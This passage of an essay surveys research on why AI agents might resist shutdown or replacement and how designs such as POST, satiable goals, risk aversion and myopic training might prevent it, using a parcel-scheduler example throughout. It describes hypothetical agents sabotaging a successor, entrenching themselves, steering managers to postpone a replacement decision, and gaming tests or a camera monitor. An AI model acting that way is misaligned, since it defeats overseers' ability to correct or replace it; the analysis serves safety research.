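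*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines uncertainty with unranked futures. It treats shutdown as part of a game in which a person signals preferences to an AI assistant, and every possible action includes an instruction to shut down or continue. It also requires the person's preferences about the task and about shutdown to be independent of each other.

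### Can an agent leave futures unranked?

The philosopher Adam Bales (2025) argues in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* that even if we expect advanced AI to avoid exploitation, it need not act as if it maximised expected utility, because there are other ways to avoid exploitation. If he is right, Omohundro's argument about the circling traveller doesn't rule out leaving some futures unranked, though it seems to count against it.

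Suppose a scheduler prefers a contract for 100 parcels in Leeds to one for 90 parcels in Leeds, but does not rank either against a contract in York. It swaps the 100-parcel contract for the York one, then swaps the York contract for the 90-parcel one. Neither swap went against its preferences, but it now has a worse contract than it started with.

The scheduler can prevent this by adopting a rule never to take an option worse than one it has already given up. It may then swap Leeds for York, but it will refuse the 90-parcel contract afterwards. Following such a plan is called resolute choice, and it doesn't require the scheduler to rank Leeds against York.

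Some philosophers consider resolute choice irrational because it lets past events affect a choice between unchanged options. Thornley replies that a designer only needs such an agent to be possible. This is a good reply if the aim is to build the agent, but the claim that a *rational* agent can accept replacement also requires resolute choice to be rationally permissible. That seems plausible to us, since the rule saves the agent from a loss by its own standards without requiring it to give up anything it prefers.

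### How POST removes the reason to resist

Thornley's 2024 theorems suggest that many agents will care whether someone presses their shutdown button. POST is meant to avoid this by having the agent lack preferences between runs of different lengths. In this work, an agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X over Y, and lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random.

Lacking a preference differs from being exactly indifferent, because a single extra parcel would turn exact indifference into a preference. An agent that satisfies POST would have no preference between a one-day run and a two-day run even if the longer one delivered a thousand extra parcels.

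Outside simple test environments, an action rarely fixes how long such an agent will run. Allowing shutdown may make a short run very likely and resisting may make it very unlikely, but both leave some chance of either length. So the worry that the agent would resist shutdown half the time need not hold. Thornley derives what the agent will do in such cases as follows.

1. Start with an agent that has preferences only between runs of the same length. Given three further conditions that Thornley expects competent agents to meet, it also has preferences only between lotteries that give some probability to all the same lengths.
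2. Assume that an agent with no preference between two outcomes won't pay to make one of them more likely. Someone with no preference between two raffle prizes, for example, wouldn't bribe the organiser to improve the odds of one.
3. The agent therefore won't accept a worse result at one length, with no better result at any other, just to change how likely the lengths are. Thornley calls this Neutrality.
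4. Neutrality says nothing about an option that is better at one length and worse at another. To cover these cases, Thornley assumes that training can set an exchange rate between utility at different lengths, and that the agent's rankings are consistent in some familiar ways.

The result is a stronger condition called Neutrality+. As Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, state it, the agent chooses X over Y whenever

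Σ u(X | l) > Σ u(Y | l)

Here u(X | l) is the expected utility of X given that the run has length l. The sum covers every length that X and Y make possible, and the formula doesn't include the probabilities of those lengths.

To prove this, Thornley compares X with a slightly worse option that gives every length an equal chance. Neutrality implies that the agent prefers X. Moving utility between the lengths of this worse option, at the agreed exchange rate, leaves the agent indifferent. Because X has a higher total than Y, such transfers can produce an option that is better than Y at some length and no worse at any. By Neutrality, the agent prefers that option to Y. Consistency then requires the agent to prefer X to Y.

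The table applies this to a scheduler that will run for either one day or two, with the two lengths weighted equally. Resisting removal takes time in which it could have delivered 100 parcels. Improving its routes takes more time on the first day but lets it deliver more parcels on the second.

| Action | Parcels in a one-day run | Parcels in a two-day run | Chance of a second day | Expected parcels | Total under Neutrality+ |
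|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow removal | 1,000 | 2,000 | 0.1 | 1,100 | 3,000 |
| Resist removal | 900 | 1,900 | 0.9 | 1,800 | 2,800 |
| Allow removal and improve the routes | 800 | 2,300 | 0.1 | 950 | 3,100 |

An agent that maximised the expected number of parcels would resist removal. One that satisfies Neutrality+ allows it, because resisting leaves the agent with 100 fewer parcels at either length. The agent also improves the routes, so it can still make investments that take time to pay off. Cullen and colleagues say that such an agent acts roughly like an expected-utility maximiser that is certain it can't affect the probability of shutdown.

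Thornley recognises exceptions. An agent might build a paperclip factory on top of its off switch simply because that was the best site. It might also treat surviving an attempt to stop it as evidence of its power. For our scheduler, successfully resisting would show that it could commandeer more vans. If it therefore expected to deliver 2,500 parcels in a two-day run after resisting, its total for resisting would rise to 3,400 and it would resist.

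Thornley expects an agent like this to put little effort into resisting, since surviving with little effort would be even stronger evidence of power. This prediction is plausible, but it depends on what the agent infers from its own survival, which POST doesn't determine.

### Training agents to be neutral

To train for POST, Cullen and colleagues reward an agent less for repeatedly choosing runs of the same length, and prevent it from seeing or remembering its earlier choices. Without that memory, the agent can't alternate between lengths, so it has to vary them at random. An earlier paper, *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, found that simple agents could learn this in a gridworld, a small grid of squares that an agent moves around.

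In the newer experiments, the agent collects coins in grids of up to five squares by five. It has a set number of moves before shutdown, but it can get more by moving onto a button. The agent plays a series of runs, and in run number i its reward for collecting a coin of value c is

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

where a is how many times it has already chosen a run of this length, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the most it could collect in a run of this length. Cullen and colleagues set λ to 0.9 and used series of 32 runs. With two lengths available, an agent on its third run has its reward multiplied by 0.9 if both earlier runs were of the length it now chooses, and by about 1.11 if neither was.

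Agents are scored on usefulness and neutrality. Usefulness is the expected share of the available coins that an agent collects, given the length of its run. Neutrality measures how evenly the agent spreads its choices over the lengths. With two lengths, it ranges from 0 for an agent that always picks the same one to 1 for an even split.

They used two standard learning algorithms, PPO and A2C, to train agents on 976 gridworlds, then tested the agents on 200 others. They also trained a language model on 400 written versions of the task, in which it chose from five courses of action.

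| Agent | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| Gridworld agent trained with PPO | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Gridworld agent trained with A2C | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Language model | 1.0 | 0.96 |

The gridworld agents scored 11% (PPO) and 18% (A2C) higher on usefulness than agents trained with an ordinary reward, perhaps because choosing at random made them less likely to overfit to the training grids. Their neutrality was far from perfect. With two lengths available, a neutrality score of 0.75 corresponds to choosing one of them about 79% of the time, and 0.96 to about 62%.

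Scores for language models differ between versions of *Towards Shutdownable Agents*. One version reports 1.00 on both measures for two models, while another reports neutrality of between 0.65 and 0.88 for four models. The second version also describes a more relevant test, in which a model could pay to influence when shutdown occurred. Models trained for POST paid 5 to 20 percentage points less often than models trained with an ordinary reward, and 17 to 27 points less often in a follow-up test.

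These results show that the training method can work on unfamiliar examples of a simple task. They are weaker evidence that it would work on an agent that has a job, understands its situation and has many ways to interfere with a handover. Cullen and colleagues call for experiments in larger and more realistic environments.

### What a neutral agent gives up

Thorstad objects that agents trained for POST sacrifice too much useful work. He compares them to someone who reasons that, whether or not they go to jail for not paying their taxes, they would be better off keeping the money. This reasoning ignores that paying makes jail less likely. Similarly, a neutral agent does as well as it can for each length of run, but ignores that it could make a longer run more likely.

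Suppose the agent can collect a coin worth 2 in a short run, or press the button and collect one worth 4 instead. An agent that always presses the button gets 4, whereas a perfectly neutral agent presses it half the time and gets 3 on average. If the second coin were worth 100, the neutral agent would average 51, and Thorstad notes that the loss has no upper limit. Both agents would still score 1 for usefulness, because that measure depends only on what an agent collects given the length of its run.

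Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that the expected number of coins would be closer to what we ordinarily mean by usefulness. But they write that an agent could do well by that standard only if it preferred longer runs, and that such an agent might resist shutdown.

Neutrality+ partly answers the objection, because it implies that an agent in the wider world won't pick a run length at random. But the agent still won't give anything up to keep itself running. If a scheduler could prevent a fatal crash by spending ten minutes on a software update, it would spend the time delivering parcels instead, unless the update helped in some other way. Its owner could install the update, or train the scheduler to value completing maintenance for its own sake.

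A neutral agent can also misjudge investments. Our scheduler improves its routes even though there is a 90% chance it won't be there on the second day to benefit, and this lowers its expected deliveries from 1,100 to 950. Training could put more weight on short runs, but the agent wouldn't adjust that weight when its real prospects changed. Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on how likely the agent would otherwise be to resist replacement, and Thorstad thinks advocates of POST have overestimated that likelihood.

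### Does POST cover replacement?

POST concerns how long an agent runs, but an agent with no preference about that may still care what a successor does with its resources. Suppose the parcel company gives the scheduler's role to a successor with a different goal, but keeps the old scheduler running for 100 days to answer questions about past deliveries. The old scheduler would also run for 100 days if it kept its role, so POST allows it to prefer keeping the role. If 100,000 parcels would be delivered if it stays and 20,000 if the successor takes over, it has as much reason to resist replacement as any other agent with the same goal.

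Under POST, the old scheduler has no reason to resist merely to run for longer if the company shuts it down after the first day. But it may still care about parcels that arrive after it has stopped, so it can prefer, among the futures in which it runs for one day, those with a better successor.

Suppose the scheduler could sabotage its successor's installation so that the company bought a better system, raising deliveries after a one-day run from 20,000 to 50,000. Sabotage would take time in which the scheduler could have delivered 1,000 parcels, however long it ran. The result would therefore rise from 20,000 to 49,000 for a one-day run and fall from 100,000 to 99,000 for a 100-day run. The total under Neutrality+ would rise from 120,000 to 148,000, so the scheduler would sabotage the installation even though it doesn't care how long it runs.

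This problem doesn't arise in the gridworlds, where nothing happens after shutdown. Thornley likewise treats a run as roughly the agent's life. A designer could try to train an agent to care only about what happens before its shutdown, which would remove its interest in the successor's work. If the agent would lose its role but keep running, the designer could train it to be neutral about how long it holds the role and to care only about what happens during that time. Such an agent would have no reason to resist an ordinary replacement, but the gridworld experiments don't show whether training could produce one.

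A neutral agent might also build other agents that resist replacement on its behalf. Thornley accepts this as a concern but notes that exact copies would be neutral too. To build a capable agent that wasn't neutral, the incumbent would have to solve the problem Salib describes of making a new system share its goals.

### Learners that ignore interruptions

In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong look for the solution in how an agent learns. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes their work as a way to make learning agents that don't resist when people modify their actions. Cullen and colleagues give Q-learning and a modified version of SARSA as examples of suitable algorithms.

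A Q-learning agent estimates the long-run reward of each action in each situation. After every step, it updates its estimate using the reward it just received and the value of the best action it could take next, whether or not it takes that action. If a person then makes it do something else, the interruption doesn't lower its estimate for the previous action. An ordinary SARSA agent uses the value of the action it actually takes next, so it can learn to avoid situations in which people tend to interrupt it.

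This protects against interruptions that temporarily override the agent's actions, but it may not protect against replacement. If the training process records replacement as the end of a run, with no further reward, even a Q-learning agent will learn to avoid it, because being replaced means losing all the reward the agent would otherwise have received.

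## How the shape of the goal and the cost of resisting change the answer

In the condition for resisting, d·(V_stay − V_rep) > c, the gap between V_stay and V_rep depends on the incumbent's goal as well as its successor. Clark thinks the goal matters much less than this suggests, and that the danger comes from how well an agent understands its situation, even if its goal is harmless. Two agents with the same goal can indeed behave very differently if only one realises it can be replaced. But equally competent agents with different goals can also lose very different amounts, or nothing, by being replaced by the same successor.

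### Five goals and one successor

Suppose the parcel company wants to replace its scheduler with a cheaper but worse one. Over 100 days, the old scheduler would deliver about 100,000 parcels on time and the new one about 80,000. The old scheduler can again cut the chance of replacement from 0.4 to 0.1, so d is 0.3. If a goal can only succeed or fail, success has a utility of 1 and failure has a utility of 0, so the expected utility is the probability of success.

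| The scheduler's goal | V_stay | V_rep | Gain from resisting |
|---|---|---|---|
| As many punctual parcels as possible | 100,000 | 80,000 | +6,000 parcels |
| At least 70,000 punctual parcels | 0.999 | 0.998 | +0.0003 |
| 10,000 medical parcels by day 10, with replacement planned for day 11 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0 |
| As many punctual parcels as possible, but disobeying a replacement decision is as bad as losing 10,000 | 100,000 | 80,000 | −4,000 parcels |
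| To be replaced | 0 | 1 | −0.3 |

The goal that fits the traditional argument best is an unlimited total, because the gain from resisting grows with the amount of work at stake. If the company handled ten times as many parcels, resisting would gain 60,000 parcels instead of 6,000, and a sacrifice that was once large enough to stop the scheduler from resisting might no longer be enough.

### A target that can be met

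The gain of 0.0003 for the scheduler with a target of 70,000 is tiny but not zero, for the same reason that Bostrom's paperclip maker keeps checking its paperclips. In his Google talk *Intro to caring about AI alignment as an EA cause*, Soares argues that small gains like this are enough to cause trouble. His example is the broom that Mickey Mouse enchants in *Fantasia* to fill a cauldron. If the broom is 99.9% sure that the cauldron is full, it will use any spare resources to become more certain, perhaps by fetching more water in case there is a leak.

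Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, call this behaviour entrenchment. They trace it to the assumptions that the agent maximises expected utility, never becomes completely certain of any fact about the world, and aims for at least a certain amount of something.

Resisting adds 0.3 × (0.999 − 0.998) = 0.0003 to the scheduler's probability of meeting its target. The scheduler would do better not to resist if resisting also lowered that probability by more than 0.0003 in some other way. For example, a one-in-a-thousand chance that a dispute over the handover would halt all deliveries would lower it by about 0.001, more than three times the gain.

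How much an agent loses by resisting also depends on its goal. Suppose resisting takes time in which the scheduler could have delivered 8,000 parcels. A scheduler that values every additional parcel, without limit, should not resist, because it would gain only 6,000 parcels by doing so. A scheduler that needs to deliver 70,000 parcels and expects to deliver 100,000 can spare the 8,000. If losing them lowers its chance of reaching the target by only 0.0001, it should resist.

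Soares is therefore right about an agent that has plenty of resources to spare and cares only about its goal. But this reason to resist replacement is so weak that almost any other concern would outweigh it, such as a slight preference for dealing honestly with the company.

A larger problem for satiable goals is that the successor may miss the target. If the target were 90,000 parcels, a successor that delivered about 80,000 would almost certainly fail, and the gain from resisting would be close to 0.3. The scheduler would then lose nearly everything it wanted if it were replaced, whereas a scheduler with an unlimited total would lose only a fifth. A satiable goal makes an agent easy to replace only if its successor is also likely to satisfy that goal.

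Once a deadline has passed, an agent may have no reason to resist replacement. Suppose the scheduler must deliver 10,000 medical parcels by day 10 and has a 0.999 probability of succeeding, while a successor taking over on the first day has a 0.95 probability. Resisting an early replacement gains 0.3 × 0.049, or about 0.015. If the company waits until day 11, resisting gains nothing. Goldstein and Robinson suggest that goals with a date attached may be particularly resistant to entrenchment, though they note that an agent unsure of the date might still entrench itself.

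Designers could also build an agent that doesn't maximise. A satisficer accepts any option whose expected utility reaches a set level. If that level is 0.99, the scheduler finds both staying and leaving acceptable, so it has no reason either to resist or not to resist. *Agents that don't become maximisers*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that a satisficer may turn itself into a maximiser, because maximising is compatible with satisficing.

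The post instead considers an agent that wants its expected utility to stay within a range that excludes the maximum. This agent can make strange choices. Suppose it wants an expected utility between 4 and 6 and has three options, worth 0, 5 and 10, one of which will disappear at random before it chooses. Of the eight fixed plans for choosing from the remaining pair, only two have an expected utility in the right range, and both make the agent's choices circular. Under one of them, it takes 0 over 5, 5 over 10 and 10 over 0. The post also concedes that the agent could mix an extreme plan with a deliberately inefficient one. A scheduler of this kind might therefore sabotage its successor and then waste some of the benefit.

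### A goal that includes accepting the decision

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) describes an agent whose goal includes obedience or human safety. Resisting shutdown would conflict so strongly with this goal that the agent accepts shutdown even when people order it by mistake. The paper assumes the agent has this goal, so it doesn't show how to build such an agent.

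The scheduler in the table has a milder version, in which disobeying a replacement decision is as bad as losing 10,000 parcels. This weight on obedience is enough when resisting gains 6,000 parcels, but not if the successor would deliver only 20,000, because resisting then gains 24,000. The scheduler would therefore obey when it estimated that little was at stake and disobey when it thought the company was making a serious mistake, which is also when an error in its own judgement could do the most harm. To rule this out, the weight has to exceed the most that resisting could ever gain. On a 100-day contract that is 100,000 parcels, assuming no successor can do worse than deliver nothing.

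The answer also depends on what the agent counts as disobedience. If the scheduler cares only about obeying decisions that the company has already made, it can avoid replacement without incurring the penalty by preventing the company from deciding to replace it. It might persuade a manager to postpone the annual review, or present its figures so that nobody thinks of replacing it. To prevent this, a designer would have to make the scheduler care about how the company reaches its decisions, which is harder to define than whether it obeyed an instruction.

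### An agent that wants to go

Goldstein and Robinson propose building AIs whose only final goal is to shut down. Such an AI would be useless if it could just press its off switch, so its designers put obstacles in the way. They might lock the switch in a safe that only a skilled code-breaker could open, and offer to open it once the AI had done enough work. An AI that can't break codes then has to work for its shutdown. One that learns to break codes will use the skill to switch itself off, which prevents it from doing harm and alerts its designers to its new ability.

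Shutdown avoids much of the problem of residual doubt, because an agent that has shut down cannot go on checking whether it succeeded. Goldstein and Robinson add that it may be impossible for an agent to believe falsely that it has shut down, since, as Descartes argued, anything that thinks can be certain it exists. They mean permanent shutdown. An AI that expected to be restarted might first build defences to protect itself while off.

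A goal of being replaced loses part of this advantage. The old scheduler may keep running on another machine after the handover, so it can still assign some chance to the company reinstating it. If it had spare resources, it might use them to prevent that.

Soares and colleagues objected in 2015 that an AI that wanted to shut down would manipulate people into shutting it down. Goldstein and Robinson give the example of an AI that should draw cute animals but draws disturbing pictures so that somebody will turn it off. They reply that this is a safe way to fail, and that the designers can try again with better obstacles. One possible obstacle is a slow shutdown, which first reduces the AI's computing power until it can no longer manipulate anybody. Misbehaving would then be a less effective way to reach its goal than doing the work.

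An employer would face the same difficulty with an agent that wanted to be replaced. Suppose the company promises to replace the scheduler after 100 days of good service, and the scheduler thinks there is a 95% chance that the company will keep its promise. If it thinks losing parcels on purpose has a 99% chance of getting it replaced, it will do that instead. The company would have to make good work more likely than bad work to lead to replacement, which might mean keeping the scheduler on when it worked badly. Such a promise is useful only if the company can afford to keep it.

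Goldstein and Robinson accept that their AI would welcome shutdown but might resist retraining that would remove its goal, because losing the goal would make it less likely to shut down. They also consider whether it might build helpers that don't want to shut down. They reply, much as Salib does, that it would be careful because safe AIs are hard to design. This reply seems weak. People want to avoid harm from a badly designed AI, but an agent that wants only to shut down has no reason to care what its helpers do afterwards.

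### What a failed attempt loses

The calculations so far have treated c as a fixed sacrifice, but resisting can also fail and leave the incumbent worse off than if it had cooperated. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, considers AIs that might plausibly defeat humanity but couldn't be confident of doing so. He argues that Omohundro's drives are less threatening in such cases than for very powerful AIs, because an AI that is less likely to win has less motive to fight. The AI's choice depends mostly on how its expected utility from cooperating compares with what it would get from winning or losing.

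For a simple version, suppose the company has already decided to replace the scheduler, which can either cooperate or fight. If q is its chance of winning, fighting has the higher expected utility only if

**q > (V_cooperate − V_lose) / (V_win − V_lose)**

Cooperating leads to 80,000 parcels, and winning a fight leads to 100,000. If a failed fight would disrupt the handover and leave only 40,000, the scheduler should fight only when its chance of winning is above two-thirds. The threshold is far higher for a scheduler that needs just 70,000 parcels. Cooperating gives it a 0.998 chance of success, winning would raise this only to 0.999, and losing would lower it almost to zero, so it should fight only when its chance of winning is above about 99.9%.

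Shulman suggests two ways to reduce the risk if people can't make AIs robustly safe. One is to build AIs whose demands people can satisfy with few resources. The other is to promise credibly that cooperation will bring an AI a good part of what it could win by fighting. In the parcel example, if the company let the old scheduler train its successor and this raised deliveries after the handover to 95,000, the threshold would rise from 67% to about 92%.

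Shulman argues in a later conference abstract, *Risk-averse preferences as AGI safety technique*, that many different utility functions would make an agent risk-averse about resources, meaning that it would prefer a smaller amount for certain to a gamble with a higher average. Salamon's talk on their joint work, *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, gives the example of AIs that want copies of a particular genome, up to some maximum. If a trillionth of the universe is enough to reach the maximum, such an AI prefers having that much for certain to a 10% chance of the whole universe, but if it needs the whole universe, it prefers the gamble.

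Salamon thinks an AI with a far higher maximum might become cautious again. It could focus on the tiny probability that unfamiliar physics would give it access to vastly more resources. Controlling a larger share of the universe would not improve its physics experiments in proportion, so it would have less reason to gamble for that share. This argument depends on the agent letting an outcome with a probability of perhaps 10⁻²⁰ dominate its plans, so it is an unreliable basis for predicting what any real system would do.

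The parcel scheduler can be risk-averse about vans for a more ordinary reason, even though its goal has no upper limit. It values every parcel equally, but its tenth van probably adds fewer on-time deliveries than its first.

### Managers and professors

People usually have a personal stake in keeping their jobs. They lose their salary if they are replaced, however good the successor is, so a large part of what they want is self-referential. Two well-known models in economics show how this affects people's behaviour at work.

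Shleifer and Vishny (1989), in *Management Entrenchment*, describe managers who invest their company's money in projects that are worth more under them than under anyone else. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a manager can choose between two projects. The first would be worth 100 to the owners if he ran it and 103 if a better manager did. The second would be worth 95 under him but only 73 under the other manager. If he chooses the first, the owners have a reason to replace him. If he chooses the second, they would lose 22 by replacing him, and he can use this to bargain for higher pay. He does better with the second project, although it is worse for the company.

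This manager lowers r without having to defy anyone, by making his replacement unprofitable for the people who decide on it. A scheduler could do the same by designing a routing system that no other program could operate.

An agent with an outcome goal has less reason to build the routing system, because the system would hamper its successor if replacement happened anyway. Suppose the system cuts the risk of replacement from 0.4 to 0.1, but also cuts what the successor could deliver from 80,000 parcels to 40,000. Without the system, the scheduler expects 0.6 × 100,000 + 0.4 × 80,000 = 92,000 parcels. With it, the scheduler expects 0.9 × 100,000 + 0.1 × 40,000 = 94,000. The gain is 2,000 parcels, compared with 6,000 if the successor could still deliver 80,000, and it would disappear if building the system took much effort. A manager who cares only about his own pay would not count the harm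 to his successor as a reason against building it.

Carmichael (1988), in *Incentives in Academics*, uses the threat of replacement to explain why universities give professors tenure, which protects them from dismissal in most circumstances. A university relies on its professors to judge candidates because few other people there understand the field. Professors who could lose their posts to better scholars would have a reason to recommend weaker ones.

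Suppose a professor values her job at 100. Recommending the best candidate would give her a more stimulating colleague, which she values at 5, but would raise her chance of losing her job by 0.2. The expected loss of 20 is larger than the gain of 5, so she recommends somebody else. If she has tenure, the added risk is zero, so she recommends the best candidate.

Severance pay can have the same effect without guaranteeing anyone's job. If the professor would receive a payment worth 80 to her, losing her job would leave her only 20 worse off. The expected loss from recommending the best candidate falls to 0.2 × 20 = 4, which is less than the 5 she gains. In the notation used for the scheduler, severance raises V_rep, while tenure makes r small whoever the university hires.

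Tenure protects professors who stop doing good work as well as those who hire good colleagues. Severance worth 120 to the professor would make her want to lose her job, and she might neglect her teaching to get dismissed, much like an AI that misbehaves in order to be shut down. An employer can limit this by refusing severance to people dismissed for misconduct. Carmichael's argument is a plausible but incomplete explanation of tenure, since universities also want to protect scholars who reach unpopular conclusions.

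### Paying an agent to accept replacement

Severance would not work on every artificial agent. A scheduler whose goal is to deliver as many parcels on time as possible can use money only if it can turn it into deliveries. To compensate it for a successor that delivers 20,000 fewer parcels, the company would have to fund about 20,000 extra deliveries, and keeping the old scheduler might then be cheaper.

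Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) examines a similar problem on a larger scale. An AI whose utility rises in proportion to its resources, and which sees a 50% chance of taking over the universe, would cooperate only if people offered it more than half the universe. The paper therefore recommends training AIs to be risk-averse, with a utility function that approximates

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars and α sets how risk-averse it is. Utility never exceeds 1, however rich the AI becomes. The paper's example sets α at 0.01 and gives the AI a choice between a 50% chance of taking over and a 51% chance that people will keep a promise to pay it. Failure on either side leaves it with nothing.

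Rebelling is worth almost exactly 0.5. Cooperating for a payment of x dollars is worth 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)), which exceeds 0.5 once x is about $394. At a discount rate of 10% a year, that is equivalent to receiving roughly 10 cents a day. If α is 10,000 times smaller, the payment must be 10,000 times larger, about $3.94 million. The AI would then be nearly risk-neutral for gambles of around $1,000 but still very cautious about large ones.

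More risk aversion isn't always better. In the paper's example, an AI can either steal $10 with a 99% chance of success or cooperate for a 51% chance of $394. That AI cooperates, but an extremely risk-averse one would steal the $10, because it cares more about getting something than about how much it gets. An agent like this might be easy for the parcel company to pay off at the handover but still commit petty thefts before then.

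These figures describe an idealised agent, and Forethought acknowledges that training can't give an AI such precise preferences. The proposal only requires that the AI generally prefer a modest payment to a less likely victory. But it fails if the AI is more confident of winning than of being paid, even if a small payment would otherwise satisfy it.

Some agents may want something that is easier to provide than money. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* recommends that developers satisfy an AI's unintended preferences when this takes few resources and the AI has not been caught behaving dangerously, provided that doing so doesn't make the AI much less useful or risk giving it more ambitious unintended goals. On this view, refusing creates a needless conflict with an AI that would have cooperated. If the old scheduler only wanted an hour of computing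 time a day to keep planning imaginary routes, the company could let it have that after the handover.

Both sides must still expect to do better from a deal than from conflict. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* uses a bargaining model to explain why conflict can break out even when both sides would do better to settle. They may disagree about who would win, and Goldstein expects this to be common between AIs and people because AI capabilities are hard to measure and AI systems are hard to interpret. In the parcel company, a scheduler that thinks its sabotage has a 90% chance of success will reject an offer that seems generous to a manager who puts the chance at 20%.

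The other obstacle in Goldstein's account is that one side may be unable to commit to keeping a promise. Once the new scheduler is running well, the company no longer needs the old one's help and could save money by cutting off its payments. An incumbent that foresees this has less reason to cooperate. Forethought expects small payments to make promises more credible, because AIs will know that people can easily afford them and can check whether people kept similar promises before.

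## What happens when the agent predicts poorly or looks only a short way ahead

An incumbent can doubt a promise about next year only if it considers next year at all. So far, the scheduler has mostly counted all 100 days equally and known roughly what its successor would deliver. Real agents may ignore everything after a certain time, give later results less weight, leave their own removal out of their predictions, or misjudge the successor.

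### Short horizons and discounting

Suppose the scheduler delivers 1,000 parcels on time each day, and the company plans to replace it after day 60 of 100. For simplicity, assume the successor would deliver nothing on time. Without discounting, replacement would reduce the value the scheduler places on the 100 days by 40%, from 100,000 on-time parcels to 60,000.

A scheduler with a 30-day horizon counts today and the next 30 days. On day 1, its forecast ends at day 31 and includes no loss. On day 31, its forecast extends to day 61, the first day it would no longer have the job.

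Discounting shrinks the loss instead of hiding it. With a daily discount factor γ, the share of the scheduler's value that lies after day 60, as it sees things on day 1, is

(γ⁶⁰ − γ¹⁰⁰) / (1 − γ¹⁰⁰)

This is about 29% when γ is 0.99 and about 0.2% when γ is 0.9.

The table shows how the loss grows as the handover approaches, measured in parcels delivered on the day of the calculation. The last column assumes that resisting lowers the chance of replacement by 0.3 and uses a day's work, or 1,000 parcels. Resisting is worthwhile once the loss the agent foresees exceeds 1,000 / 0.3, or about 3,333 parcels.

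| Scheduler | Loss seen on day 1 | Day 31 | Day 51 | Day 60 | Resisting first pays on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts all days equally | 40,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 | Day 1 |
| Discount factor 0.99 | 18,100 | 24,500 | 29,900 | 32,800 | Day 1 |
| Discount factor 0.9 | 18 | 420 | 3,400 | 8,900 | Day 51 |
| 30-day horizon | 0 | 1,000 | 21,000 | 30,000 | Day 34 |

Short-sightedness therefore delays the agent's incentive to resist replacement but may not remove it, because the period the agent considers moves forward as time passes. The deadline for a goal such as delivering the medical parcels by day 10 stays fixed.

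The delay can still matter a lot to the company. If the scheduler can resist only by spending 40 days building a routing system, it would have to start by day 21. With a discount factor of 0.9, it values the loss on that day at only about 150 parcels, so it won't start. But if it can resist in an afternoon by locking the company out of its accounts, the incentive is just as troublesome when it arrives late.

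A moving horizon also makes the agent disagree with its later self. On day 10 the scheduler looks ahead to day 40, so it can see that resisting on day 34 would lose 1,000 parcels, but not the benefit, which starts on day 61. It would therefore agree on day 10 to let the company take away its means of resisting, although it would refuse the same request on day 34. Asking early does not work on a scheduler with a constant discount factor, because it values the benefit of resisting on day 51 in the same proportion to its cost whether it compares them on day 1 or on day 51. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, note that this kind of exponential discounting is the only scheme that both stays the same whatever the date and keeps an agent's preferences consistent over time.

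Impatience can make an agent less useful. With a daily discount factor of 0.9, the scheduler wouldn't give up 100 parcels today for van maintenance that would save 1,000 parcels in 30 days, because it values those 1,000 at only about 42 today. Thornley describes this trade-off between an agent's patience and how easy it is to control. Theorems that show a general tendency to avoid shutdown usually assume a patient agent.

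### Training an agent to be short-sighted

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a training method that tries to keep the benefits of foresight while removing the incentive to plan for later rewards. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to maximise the total of its present and future rewards. Under their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, each action is worth only

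immediate reward + the overseer's approval

The overseer's approval of an action reflects how useful they expect it to be later, and must not depend on what the action actually leads to. An agent can then learn to invest for the future, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer.

One training method is meant to prevent plans in which a step earns little by itself but lets the agent collect undeserved reward later. In one experiment, an agent moved blocks around a small grid monitored by a camera. Ordinary training taught it to block the camera and then score twice, whereas an agent trained by this method scored with one block, as intended. In another experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training led it to write tests that were trivially easy to pass. The model trained by the new method earned less of the measured reward, but its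 programs did better on separate, higher-quality tests.

Farquhar and colleagues also prove that when an agent trained this way chooses an action, it has an incentive to control its current state and reward but not its later ones. Training would therefore give the scheduler no reason to keep its job tomorrow. It would accept a handover planned for tonight unless resisting improved today's score.

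The overseer's approval could bring back the incentive to avoid being replaced. Suppose a manager approves of a routing system that should improve deliveries, but doesn't notice that no other program could run it. The scheduler will learn to build such systems, which will make the scheduler harder for the company to replace. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the agent also has an incentive to manipulate whoever gives the approval. The incentive to avoid replacement also depends heavily on how long a step is. If one step covered a year's work, the scheduler could gain within that step by keeping its role.

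Farquhar and colleagues claim only that their method of myopic training removes an incentive that reinforcement learning would otherwise create. A system trained this way can still behave as if it planned ahead, just as a language model trained to predict the next word can write coherent paragraphs. If its developers have given it a character with long-term aims, it may pursue them. The method also rules out good strategies that no overseer would have recognised, such as the move by the Go program AlphaGo that top players first thought was a blunder. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend the method for current systems, because they think the harm it would prevent is still limited.

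### An agent that leaves itself out of its predictions

An agent can look far ahead and still fail to notice that it won't be the one acting then. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) examines this in a model where, at every step, an agent chooses both an action in the world and the policy that will choose its next action. A policy is a rule that specifies what to do after any sequence of events.

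An agent is called ignorant if it predicts the future as if its present policy will keep making all the decisions, and realistic if it predicts what the new policy would do. Both kinds of agent judge the results by their present utility function.

Suppose somebody offers the scheduler ten extra deliveries if it hands its decisions to a program that will deliver only 20,000 parcels. The ignorant scheduler imagines that it will still be planning the routes, so it expects to deliver 100,000 parcels if it refuses and 100,010 if it accepts, and it accepts. The realistic scheduler expects only 20,010 deliveries if it accepts, so it refuses.

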